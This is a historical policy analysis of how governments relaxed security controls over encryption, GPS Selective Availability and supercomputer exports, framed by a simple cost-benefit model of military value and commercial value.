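Growth rates matter much more than starting values. Doubling the technology's initial military value would keep control worthwhile for only about 2.3 more years. If military value grows two-thirds as fast as civilian value, control stays worthwhile three times as long, and if it grows just as fast, control stays worthwhile indefinitely.

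This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts that commercial growth alone will lead governments to release a technology. Improvements to a general-purpose technology often have military uses too. Better chips went into telephones and calculators, but also into more accurate missiles and better intelligence equipment. Governments may also come to see a commercially important technology as a source of national power. *How Geopolitics is Changing the Economics of Innovation* (Chatterji and Murray, 2025) documents that governments increasingly try to control critical technologies instead of encouraging them to spread internationally. In the model, such governments act as if *m* had caught up with *g*.

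Control can also stop being worthwhile without any commercial growth. Suppose that civilian and military values stay constant, but rivals learn to make the technology, so that *q* falls from 0.8 at a rate of 0.3 a year. Control again stops being worthwhile after about seven years. A historian who knew only the date of release could not tell whether it resulted from commercial growth or from rivals learning to make the technology.

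### What the model leaves out

The formula treats the state as a single decision-maker that bears every gain and loss. In practice, a security agency gets much of the benefit of control, while companies and their customers bear most of the civilian losses. The agency may keep controlling a technology long after *B* has passed *qM*, unless a company, a court or another department forces it to take those losses into account. Some of the people who lose out will never complain, because they do not know about the products that control prevented.

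Agencies also have their own interests. Control can bring them staff, money and influence, so they may want to keep it even when the military benefit is small. But an agency may also want to give up a technology that still has military value, as ARPA did when it offered its network to AT&T, and the model does not account for this.

It also treats military value only as a reason for control, which is wrong once the armed forces buy from civilian suppliers. If export limits reduce a chipmaker's sales, the company has less to spend on the next generation of chips, and the Pentagon will be among the customers who have to wait for them. Perry's argument for buying commercial technology depended on this link. But relying on a few private factories can also give a government a new reason to control who owns them and where they sell.

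Values seldom change as smoothly as the formula assumes. A war could multiply *M* within weeks. If a foreign company offered an equivalent product, *q* might fall from 0.8 to below 0.1, and control would immediately stop being worthwhile, even if the civilian market had not changed.

Perhaps the most important omission is partial control. Governments can restrict only the newest version, only exports or only the work they paid for, as the Pentagon did with VHSIC while ordinary chips stayed on sale. A well-chosen partial restriction keeps most of *M* and destroys little of *B*. Commercial growth might then shrink the controlled part of a technology without ending control.

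Nobody can settle these questions by putting real numbers into the formula, because a military advantage has no market price. Slomovic faced the same difficulty when judging whether the Pentagon's spending on chips was worthwhile. The model is useful mainly for showing which quantity each explanation depends on.

### Rival causes

Several other causes could loosen control while a civilian market happened to be growing. Each should leave different evidence.

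| Cause | What changes in the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | *B* rises | Officials relax a rule after civilian sales grow, and give the lost sales as their reason |
| Foreign availability | *q* falls | Officials relax a rule soon after foreign suppliers offer an equivalent |
| Ease of copying | *q* falls | Control fails where people can reproduce the technology cheaply, even if nobody earns much from it |
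| Détente | *M* falls | Control loosens when relations with a rival improve, and tightens when they worsen |
| Ideology | Officials give *B* more weight, whatever its size | A government that believes in markets releases many technologies at once, including some of little commercial value |
| A military substitute | *M* falls for the older technology | The armed forces let go after getting a version of their own |

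The ARPANET fits the last row best, while ideology helped to shape the NSFNET's later replacement by company networks.

The causes are much harder to separate for chips, because the growth of the civilian market also spread the technology abroad. American companies set up assembly plants in lower-wage countries, and Japan's share of the world's integrated-circuit production rose from 17.8 per cent in 1978 to 30.1 per cent in 1985. When the VHSIC contractors complained that security rules would give the Japanese an advantage, they were arguing both that they could lose sales and that the rules might not stop other countries from getting advanced chips anyway.

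Commercial value may thus loosen control partly in an indirect way, by funding the foreign factories that make control ineffective. To separate this effect from the direct one, we need technologies whose value and ease of copying did not rise together. These could be technologies that people could copy easily before they earned much money, or ones that earn a great deal but need equipment that very few countries can build.

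## Why did security agencies fail to keep encryption and civilian computer security to themselves?

Strong encryption was easy to copy long before it was worth much to business. University researchers published its central ideas in 1976 and 1977, but internet commerce took off only in the mid-1990s. If the security agencies lost control in the 1970s, a large market for encryption cannot have been the reason.

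The NSA reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. These goals are hard to achieve together because strong encryption in everyday products helps protect American messages but also makes foreign ones harder to read.

### Public-key encryption

Older encryption systems use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the two parties must first share the key safely. An online shop cannot do that with every new customer. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, uses a pair of keys instead. Anyone can scramble a message with the key the shop publishes, but only the shop's private key can unscramble it. A new customer can then send a card number that an eavesdropper cannot read, even with the public key. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) explains that the same research produced digital signatures, which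 let a customer check that a message really comes from the bank.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT designed RSA, a practical version of public-key encryption based on multiplying two prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, their product is 33, and a sender could encrypt the number 2 by cubing it to get 8. The recipient would raise 8 to the seventh power, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which is 2. To work out the private number, 7, an eavesdropper must split 33 into its primes. That is easy for 33, but nobody knew how to do it in a reasonable time for a product hundreds of digits long.

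### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked companies for a way to encrypt the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted the best design, but the bureau could not judge how strong it was, so it asked the NSA to evaluate it. In 1977 a modified version of IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other companies also adopted.

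Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the design so that it could read messages encrypted with it. Their main evidence was the key, which was only 56 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and the time an attacker needs to try them all. Landau says an earlier IBM design used 64 bits, which allows 256 times as many keys. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, a thesis on technology politics that uses cryptography as one case, Leung (2019) says the NSA had the key length cut by more than half. Landau and Leung may be referring to different IBM designs.

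The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared the NSA of tampering. It found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S boxes, a central part of the scrambling process. But outsiders could not check this finding, because IBM kept some of its design criteria secret at the NSA's request.

Later evidence mostly supports the committee. In the early 1990s, researchers showed that DES resisted attacks that IBM and the NSA had known about in 1975 but kept secret. But the critics were right to worry about the key. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought that a machine to try every key would cost $10 million to $12 million and take six months to ten years. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation cracked DES with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The committee had reported only that DES should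 be adequate for five to ten years.

The NSA came to regret DES. In the 1980s it offered approved organisations secret algorithms sealed inside tamper-proof chips, and it announced that it would not support renewing DES in 1988. Banks had already spent heavily on DES, and a representative of the American Bankers' Association complained of lost momentum. The bureau renewed the standard over the NSA's objections.

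### Pressure on researchers

Diffie, Hellman and the RSA inventors had no security clearances and did not work for the NSA, so the agency tried to control their work through their funding, conferences and patents instead.

In 1977, according to Leung, NSA officials told Fred Weingarten of the National Science Foundation (NSF) that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over cryptographic research. When he challenged this, they backed down and asked to review grant proposals instead, and NSF agreed. The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not pressed NSF to refuse grants. Both accounts can be true, since asking to review proposals is different from pressing NSF to reject them.

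That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a forthcoming conference might break export law. Several universities backed their researchers, and the conference went ahead. The committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. It found no government harassment of scientists, but conceded that the vagueness of the rules was "not conducive to creative scholarly work".

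The patent system gave the NSA a clearer legal power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can ask the Patent Office to keep an invention secret for a year at a time. In 1978 the NSA used this power against George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance inventor. Davida went public, his chancellor denounced the agency, and the NSA withdrew the secrecy order. It also lifted Nicolai's after protests in the press. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived".

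These two cases got unusual attention. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), cites a former NSA director's testimony that the agency had sponsored 260 secrecy orders over the years and rescinded 62 in a single year. Weingarten had by then moved to the OTA and managed the programme behind the study, so the people who produced it knew the dispute from one side.

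The director who gave that testimony, Admiral Bobby Inman, had warned in a 1979 speech that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography would seriously damage intelligence gathering. He then asked the American Council on Education to consider limits on publication. The council's study group would accept only a voluntary system, in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publishing. Many did, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than one in ten papers.

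The NSA later asked Xerox to suppress a paper by Merkle, who then worked there, and Xerox complied. But a reviewer objected and put the paper on the internet, and the NSA dropped its request.

Scientists outside cryptography also came under pressure. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from an optics meeting. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1982 review concluded that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology and harm security.

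On 21 September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which said the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If federally funded research at universities and laboratories needed control, the government should classify it, and the funding agency should decide whether classification was needed before awarding the grant. But the directive left restrictions in existing statutes in place, including the export laws Meyer had cited. The OTA concluded that the directive had failed to resolve the dispute.

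### The fight over civilian computers

A year earlier, Reagan had extended the NSA's authority well beyond secret codes. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145, made the agency's director the national manager for the security of government communications and computers, with the power to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for protecting them. The directive covered unclassified information whose loss could harm national security, and officials were to encourage and help private companies to protect such information too. In a 1992 internal memo quoted by Leung, an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

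National Security Decision Directive 145 responded to a real threat. Landau writes that, from the early 1970s, Soviet agents intercepted the telephone calls of American defence contractors, which AT&T increasingly sent by microwave radio. The NSA also had expertise that no civilian agency could match. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the directive a positive step.

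Opponents objected to putting defence and national security officials in charge. By the OTA's classification, these officials held 12 of the 22 seats on the committee that would write the detailed policies. Congress had already given the Bureau of Standards the job of setting computer standards, and manufacturers no longer knew which agency to follow. The NSA insisted that its role with companies was only advisory, but contractors disagreed.

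The administration made matters worse in October 1986 with the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its definition of sensitive information included economic, industrial and agricultural data. At about the same time, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the NSA visited companies that sold access to databases and asked them how they might control their subscribers. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

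Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting unclassified civilian government systems, with the NSA's "technical advice and assistance" where appropriate. Businesses had complained, but constitutional and bureaucratic concerns mattered more than commercial ones. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* attributes the law to Congress's belief that a military intelligence agency should not control unclassified information.

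The NSA recovered much of its influence through that clause about advice. In 1989 it signed an agreement with the bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to set up a working group with three members from each agency. NIST wanted a standard for digital signatures and preferred RSA. The NSA objected because RSA could also encrypt messages, and official approval would help spread strong encryption. After 18 meetings in 13 months, two NIST officials wrote: "We're not getting anywhere; these issues aren't technical, they're policy." NIST eventually adopted an NSA design that could sign messages but not encrypt them, although most companies preferred RSA.

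### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption that the government could unlock. The Clipper chip, which the NSA designed, would go into telephones and scramble calls. The government would split each chip's key into two parts and give each part to a different agency. Police with a court order could combine the parts and listen to the call. This arrangement is called key escrow.

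The scheme was voluntary, and the administration tried to make it attractive. Clipper's algorithm was much stronger than DES, and the State Department promised to relax export controls on products that used the chip. But companies doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones whose calls American officials could decrypt, and civil liberties groups feared that the scheme would become compulsory. Leung reports that FBI files released in 1995 confirmed that the bureau wanted to move toward a mandate. All but two of the 320 public comments on the proposed standard were negative, and the Department of Energy was among the objectors. Researchers at AT&T, which made the telephones, found that users could easily bypass the escrow mechanism.

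Clipper failed because too few people bought it. According to Landau, the FBI bought 9,000 Clipper telephones to start the market, and other customers bought fewer than 8,000, mostly in Venezuela and the Middle East. In 1996 the administration proposed a software version in which "trusted third parties" would hold the keys instead of government agencies. It again offered companies easier exports in return, and again few took part.

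### Export rules and the 40-bit limit

Americans could legally use any encryption at home, but exporting strong encryption required a licence, which officials rarely granted. In 1992 the NSA agreed to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. According to Landau, a personal computer at the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. The table shows how long the same computer would have needed for longer keys.

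| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | About 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | About 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits (common today) | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 2.6 × 10^25 years |

Export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. Business customers wanted encryption built into the software they already used. Software companies did not want to sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, so many avoided strong encryption altogether. This let the NSA influence what encryption Americans used without asking Congress for a domestic ban.

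Companies complained that foreign competitors were taking their customers. Leung cites studies that put the lost sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars but does not say who funded the studies. Their funding matters because such estimates depend on a guess about what foreign customers would have bought, and American software companies had an interest in a high figure. The Software Publishers Association, the industry's trade group, also had an interest in the outcome, but its count of encryption products was easier to check. It found 210 foreign products and 288 American ones.

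In 1993 Steve Walker, a former NSA official then running a computer security company, told Congress that the government was "crippling a vital American industry's exporting ability". Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the export controls, but dropped it after Vice President Al Gore promised an alternative based on key recovery.

The companies' case gained more independent support in 1996 from the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies. Its committee, led by former Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam, found that export controls had weakened products sold at home and made it harder for American companies to keep their lead. It judged that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Members of Congress then introduced several bills to loosen the rules, while the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, warned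 that unbreakable encryption would "devastate" the fight against crime and terrorism.

The administration gave way in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department's export rules. In September 1998 it let companies send encryption products to their foreign subsidiaries and brought the permitted key lengths closer to those on the world market. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length. Retail products were those sold widely, not tailored to particular customers, and not intended to protect communications infrastructure. Other products could still need a licence, and the rules were stricter for government buyers.

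### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a student at Berkeley in 1990 and wanted to put it online. The export rules required a licence even for source code, the version of a program that people can read, so he sued in 1995. Courts almost never reviewed export decisions unless someone claimed a constitutional right, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999).

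The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), holding that the encryption rules violated the First Amendment by making him get permission before publishing. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

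The victory was narrow and did not last. Fletcher distinguished source code from code meant only for machines, which was most of what companies sold. One of the three judges dissented, and another joined Fletcher but found merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases. Later in 1999 the court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government issued its new rules before any rehearing took place.

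### Which pressure worked?

Security agencies lost different controls for different reasons. The NSA lost control over the publication of encryption research between 1977 and the early 1980s because researchers outside the agency had made the discoveries, universities defended them, and the agency's legal powers were too uncertain for it to risk a public fight. Commercial value played little part, since hardly anyone was making money from public-key encryption at the time.

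The market mattered much more to the export rules, which loosened after internet trade had begun to grow and companies had spent years complaining about lost sales. The 2000 rules also freed the goods with the largest market but kept controls on sales to governments. In Landau's account, the NSA feared that Congress would impose a broader change and preferred to write the new rules with the administration. The market affected the rules because companies had a reason to lobby and members of Congress had a reason to listen, not simply because officials decided that trade was worth more than intelligence.

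Foreign products strengthened the companies' argument, because refusing an American company a licence gained the NSA little once foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. But the main controls lasted more than six years after Walker presented evidence of foreign competition in 1993, so foreign availability was not enough to end them.

Software was also hard to control because it was easy to copy. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that let anyone encrypt email with public keys. It spread over the internet, and programmers from Amsterdam to Auckland helped improve it. Prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann had broken export law but dropped the case in 1996. No large company stood to gain from the program, and the government could not recall it. Vermeer (2024) argues more generally in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform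 AI Governance* that governments find it far harder to control non-physical things than physical ones.

Yet most people did not look for such a program and used whatever encryption came with their software. Export rules kept that encryption weak for years. In 1991 a determined foreign spy could get strong encryption, but an ordinary office worker often needed extra effort to get it. In the earlier model, *q*, the chance that control keeps a technology from rivals, had fallen well before *B*, its civilian cost, was large enough to force a change. The controls outlived much of their purpose because the people who bore that cost did not yet have enough influence.

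Free-speech litigation probably did the least to loosen the rules for companies. The government had begun to relax them before the Ninth Circuit's decision, which would not have freed most commercial products anyway. But the decision may have made officials less confident that they could defend the old system in court.

### What the agencies gained and what they kept

The agencies can fairly argue that delaying the spread of encryption was worthwhile. Even the National Research Council's report, according to Leung, recorded an FBI concession that export controls may have slowed it. Google began encrypting Gmail by default only in 2010, more than thirty years after RSA was invented. The government did not cause some of that delay, since customers rarely asked for security and online payments arrived late. But while popular products had weak encryption, the NSA could read more of what it collected.

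Freeh's prediction about crime has held up less well. Landau found that police reported encountering encryption in a number of state wiretaps between 2000 and 2011, but that encryption defeated them only once. Those figures predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging and exclude intelligence work.

The NSA also came to need strong commercial encryption itself. In 1997 NIST opened an international competition to replace DES. The NSA tested the entries but did not choose the winner. A Belgian design won and became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. Two years later the NSA approved it for classified information, and the agency later backed a wider set of public algorithms so that American forces could communicate securely with new allies.

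The NSA did not give up its other methods. NIST still depended on its advice, and in 2006 approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The method relied on two constants of unexplained origin, and researchers at Microsoft showed that anyone who knew how the constants were related could predict its output. RSA Security, a leading supplier, made the method the default in one of its products. NIST did not advise against using it until after the 2013 disclosures. The NSA has never admitted knowing how the constants were related, but Landau considers the evidence that it knew strong.

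Landau also argues that by dropping its opposition to exports, the NSA strengthened its case for more money to break into computer networks. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but the message is still readable on the sender's and recipient's computers, so an agency that can get into either one does not need to break the code.

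## Did satellite navigation and fast computers follow the same path?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) was much harder to copy than an encryption program. It consists of 24 satellites and the ground stations that control them, which the Pentagon developed and deployed over two decades for about $10 billion. The Pentagon still runs it, but civilians anywhere can use one of its signals for free, and that signal has carried no deliberate errors since 2000. Fast computers were also hard to copy at first, when a few American companies made nearly all of them. They became easier to buy or assemble every year, so export officials repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed a licence.

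### Two signals from the same satellites

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With distances from four satellites, it can calculate its position and correct its own clock. A timing error of a ten-millionth of a second throws a distance off by 30 metres.

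GPS satellites sent a precise signal and a coarse one, according to *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a summary of a RAND study for the White House. The Pentagon encrypted the precise signal for its own forces and other approved users. Anyone with a receiver could use the coarse signal, but the Pentagon could make it less accurate using a feature called Selective Availability. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes the two techniques this feature used. The satellites varied the timing of their signals, which caused changing errors in the distances that receivers calculated, and broadcast slightly false information about their own positions. A security module in military receivers removed both errors.

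Under Selective Availability, the armed forces added errors to the civilian signal. Roughly 95 per cent of a civilian receiver's readings fell within about 100 metres of the true position, compared with about 30 metres without the errors. The military signal was specified at 21 metres, so most of the armed forces' advantage in accuracy came from these added errors.

The United States promised civilians access to GPS long before the system became fully operational in 1995. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was ready. He was largely confirming existing policy, since the system's planners had always intended some civilian access. GPS had almost no commercial market in 1983, and this first opening was meant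 to improve air safety.

The market then grew despite the degraded signal. By 1995 civilian users outnumbered military ones by about ten to one. Pace and colleagues estimated that the civilian market was only three times the size of the military one, perhaps because military equipment cost more, but they expected it to be eight times the size by the end of the decade.

### How civilians cancelled the errors

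An accuracy of 100 metres was enough for a hiker but not for a ship entering a harbour in fog. Civilians solved the problem with differential correction. A ground station at a precisely surveyed location compares its known distance from each satellite with the distance the GPS signal gives. If the GPS distance is 40 metres too long, the station broadcasts that error, and nearby receivers subtract it from their own measurements. The method works because a satellite's timing error affects every receiver equally, and false information about the satellite's position affects nearby receivers almost equally. The correction becomes less accurate farther from the station.

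Selective Availability did make this more difficult, because the error kept changing and stations had to keep sending new corrections. The National Research Council calculated how long a correction would last without it. A satellite's clock drifts by about 5 parts in 10 trillion, and light travels 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, so the time before the drift adds an error of 20 centimetres is

*t* = 0.2 / (3 × 10⁸ × 5 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes.

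Even with Selective Availability switched on, commercial and government correction services routinely achieved accuracies close to one metre in the United States and most populated parts of the world, far better than the military signal's 21 metres. The Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were paying to remove errors that another part of the government was adding, and were planning services that would together cover the whole country.

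The Pentagon argued that Selective Availability was still useful because an enemy would probably use the coarse signal, which was easier. If an enemy did use correction stations, American forces could jam or destroy them. The council doubted this. A station was small and cheap, took less than an hour to install, and could broadcast in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. An enemy capable of building GPS-guided weapons could also operate such a station. It could also use Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, which did not degrade its civilian signal. The council concluded that relying on Selective Availability was a strategy that "will ultimately fail".

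Selective Availability had also caused problems for the Pentagon, which switched it off during the Gulf War because it had too few military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones.

Pace and colleagues were more cautious about commercial arguments. Their full report, *The Global Positioning System* (1995), found that Selective Availability made little difference to the missiles that most worried American planners. GPS could improve the accuracy of a Scud or a North Korean No Dong missile by 20 to 25 per cent, but the degraded signal already provided most of that improvement, and the missiles would still be inaccurate. They judged hostile use of GPS a minor threat at the time, though they expected accurate cruise missiles to become more dangerous. On whether the government should be able to block civilian correction services, they put security and public safety first, writing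 that commercial concerns were "important, but of lower national priority."

### How the Pentagon stopped degrading the signal

Both 1995 studies recommended that the armed forces develop ways of denying GPS to an enemy in one area, especially by jamming. A jammer drowns out the satellites' weak signals with a stronger one. Jamming would also stop an enemy from using corrected GPS, which Selective Availability could not do, and would leave civilians elsewhere unaffected.

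Jamming the coarse signal would also have caused trouble for American forces, because most military receivers needed that signal to find the encrypted one. The council therefore recommended receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly. It thought the armed forces could learn to operate during jamming in less than three years.

Congress wanted the same exchange. A provision in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report* prohibited Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan that included effective ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996 the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) said the government intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, giving the armed forces time to prepare, and that the president would review its use every year from 2000. The Defense Department would continue to buy, operate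 and maintain the satellites.

The president ended Selective Availability at the first review, six years before the deadline. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that the Secretary of Defense had recommended the change in coordination with other departments and the Director of Central Intelligence. They had concluded that it would best serve transport safety, science and commerce. He added that threat assessments had found it would have "minimal impact on national security", and that the armed forces had shown they could deny GPS signals in a particular region.

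The satellites stopped adding errors shortly after midnight Washington time on the night of 1 May. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares readings taken over 24 hours at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, before and after the change.

| Date | Radius containing 95% of positions |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2000, with Selective Availability | 45.0 metres |
| 3 May 2000, without it | 6.3 metres |

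The area in which a user might be located therefore shrank to about a fiftieth of its earlier size. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* notes that the Kentucky receiver used two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere, so an ordinary civilian receiver would have been less accurate. Users did not need a new receiver to benefit.

The government kept the ability to switch Selective Availability (SA) back on, and the Air Force planned to include it in the next generation of satellites, GPS III. In 2007 a government advisory board objected that this made other countries distrust the system (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Ditch Selective Degradation*). The board's chairman, former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, said he could not "conceive any scenario in which SA has any credibility today" (Government Executive, *Pentagon urged not to use ability to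 degrade GPS signals*, 2007). On 18 September 2007 the government decided to buy the new satellites without the feature (Office of Space Commerce, *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*). American forces still had encrypted signals, which are harder to jam and imitate, and could still jam the civilian signal locally.

### What GPS adds to the commercial explanation

GPS supports the commercial explanation better than the ARPANET does. Officials cited commercial interests when they improved the civilian signal, which already had a large market. The National Research Council had given them one consultant's estimate that the market for GPS receivers and systems would reach $64 billion by 2004 without Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal, but only $42 billion with it. The council also hoped that ending the degradation would discourage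 other countries from building rival systems, but Europe later built one.

The forecast was very uncertain. Pace and colleagues cite an industry group's projection of only $8.5 billion in commercial GPS equipment sales in 2000. Today's benefits are much larger, but officials in 2000 could not have known how large they would become. In a 2019 study for NIST, the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s. RTI asked experts what each industry would have used without GPS and valued the difference. Most of the benefit came after 2010, so much of it may be a result of the better signal.

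The security case for control had also weakened. In the earlier model's terms, correction services had reduced *q*, the chance that control works, and local jamming had given the armed forces a better way to protect *M*, the military value. Commercial value gave officials a reason to act, but the Pentagon agreed only when it expected to lose very little. GPS therefore does not show that a government will give up an important military advantage because civilians would gain more.

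The Pentagon kept most of its authority over GPS. The defence budget still paid for the system, and the armed forces still ran it. Of the five signs of security control, only access to the system clearly changed, and the most secure signals remained restricted. Ramon Lopez, an aviation journalist, reported that a 1995 study for Congress had recommended this arrangement, in which the Pentagon would keep control of GPS but lose the power to make civilians' signals less accurate.

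### Speed limits for computers

The US government restricted exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and find submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the government, reports that until the mid-1980s American companies needed permission to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical because manufacturers in many countries were selling millions of them through countless shops and dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed models such as the IBM PC-XT from export controls.

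Governments could still keep track of supercomputers. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS rating from its hardware, without running a program on it. They worked out how many operations its processors could theoretically perform each second and adjusted for word length, the number of binary digits a processor handles at once. This let them compare machines with different designs. But the rating largely ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors, so two machines with the same rating might perform very differently on a nuclear simulation.

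The table shows how the limit rose. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives most of the figures. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and the table gives the limits for the third, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

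| Date | Limit above which an export needed a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000, with no separate military limit |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 |
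| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The limit was still 195 MTOPS in 1993 and had risen almost a thousandfold by 2002. In 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many desktops would have needed a licence before they could be sent to a Chinese civilian. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate such controls agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of calculations a second.

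The first of these increases had an openly commercial purpose. In September 1993 a government committee on promoting exports proposed raising the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, though Japan would agree only to 1,500. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics earlier that year, an employee had challenged him about the limit, because the company's workstations were now fast enough to count as supercomputers.

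### The range in which a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method that officials could reuse as computers improved. They argued that a speed limit makes sense only if some important military tasks require very fast computers, a hostile country is capable of carrying out those tasks, and governments can keep the computers from that country.

Let *L* be the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country can get despite the controls, either from abroad or by building it. Let *A* be the lowest speed, above *L*, that an important military task requires. A limit *T* is then useful if

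*L* ≤ *T* < *A*

If officials set *T* below *L*, they burden exporters without stopping anyone from getting the computers. If they set it above *A*, they allow sales of the machines they are trying to restrict.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one group of military research and design tasks that needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, that needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would cover both groups. But they expected *L* to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. If they were right, the controls would soon stop covering the least demanding tasks in the first group, and then those in the second.

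*A* can also fall, because better software lets people do the same task on a slower machine. The F-22 fighter's designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. New military tasks that need faster machines can keep the range open only if they appear quickly enough.

Goodman and colleagues also considered where within the range to set the limit. A cautious government could set it just above *L* and restrict everything it could. But if many customers wanted computers just above that speed, and few military tasks needed them, the government might accept a small loss of security for the extra sales. They did not try to estimate the value of the sales or the security, but their suggestion comes close to the commercial explanation, because the size of a market would affect how much security the government gives up.

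Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It was getting harder to find an extremely important task that a hostile country could carry out, but only with a computer that governments could still control.

### The auditors' objections

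The government used the 1995 study to justify the 1996 limits, but Congress's auditors thought it was a weak basis for them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study for calling computers uncontrollable without measuring what controlling them would cost. According to the study, officials might begin to lose track of a model of computer after 200 to several thousand sales. The study also failed to assess what China, Russia and other countries could do with fast computers, although the government had requested that assessment. The study's principal author said that the necessary data did not exist.

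GAO found that foreign companies were not freely supplying such machines either. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls like America's, and computers made in China, Russia and India had limited capabilities. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the military limit when, according to their own study, they could not control computers below 4,000.

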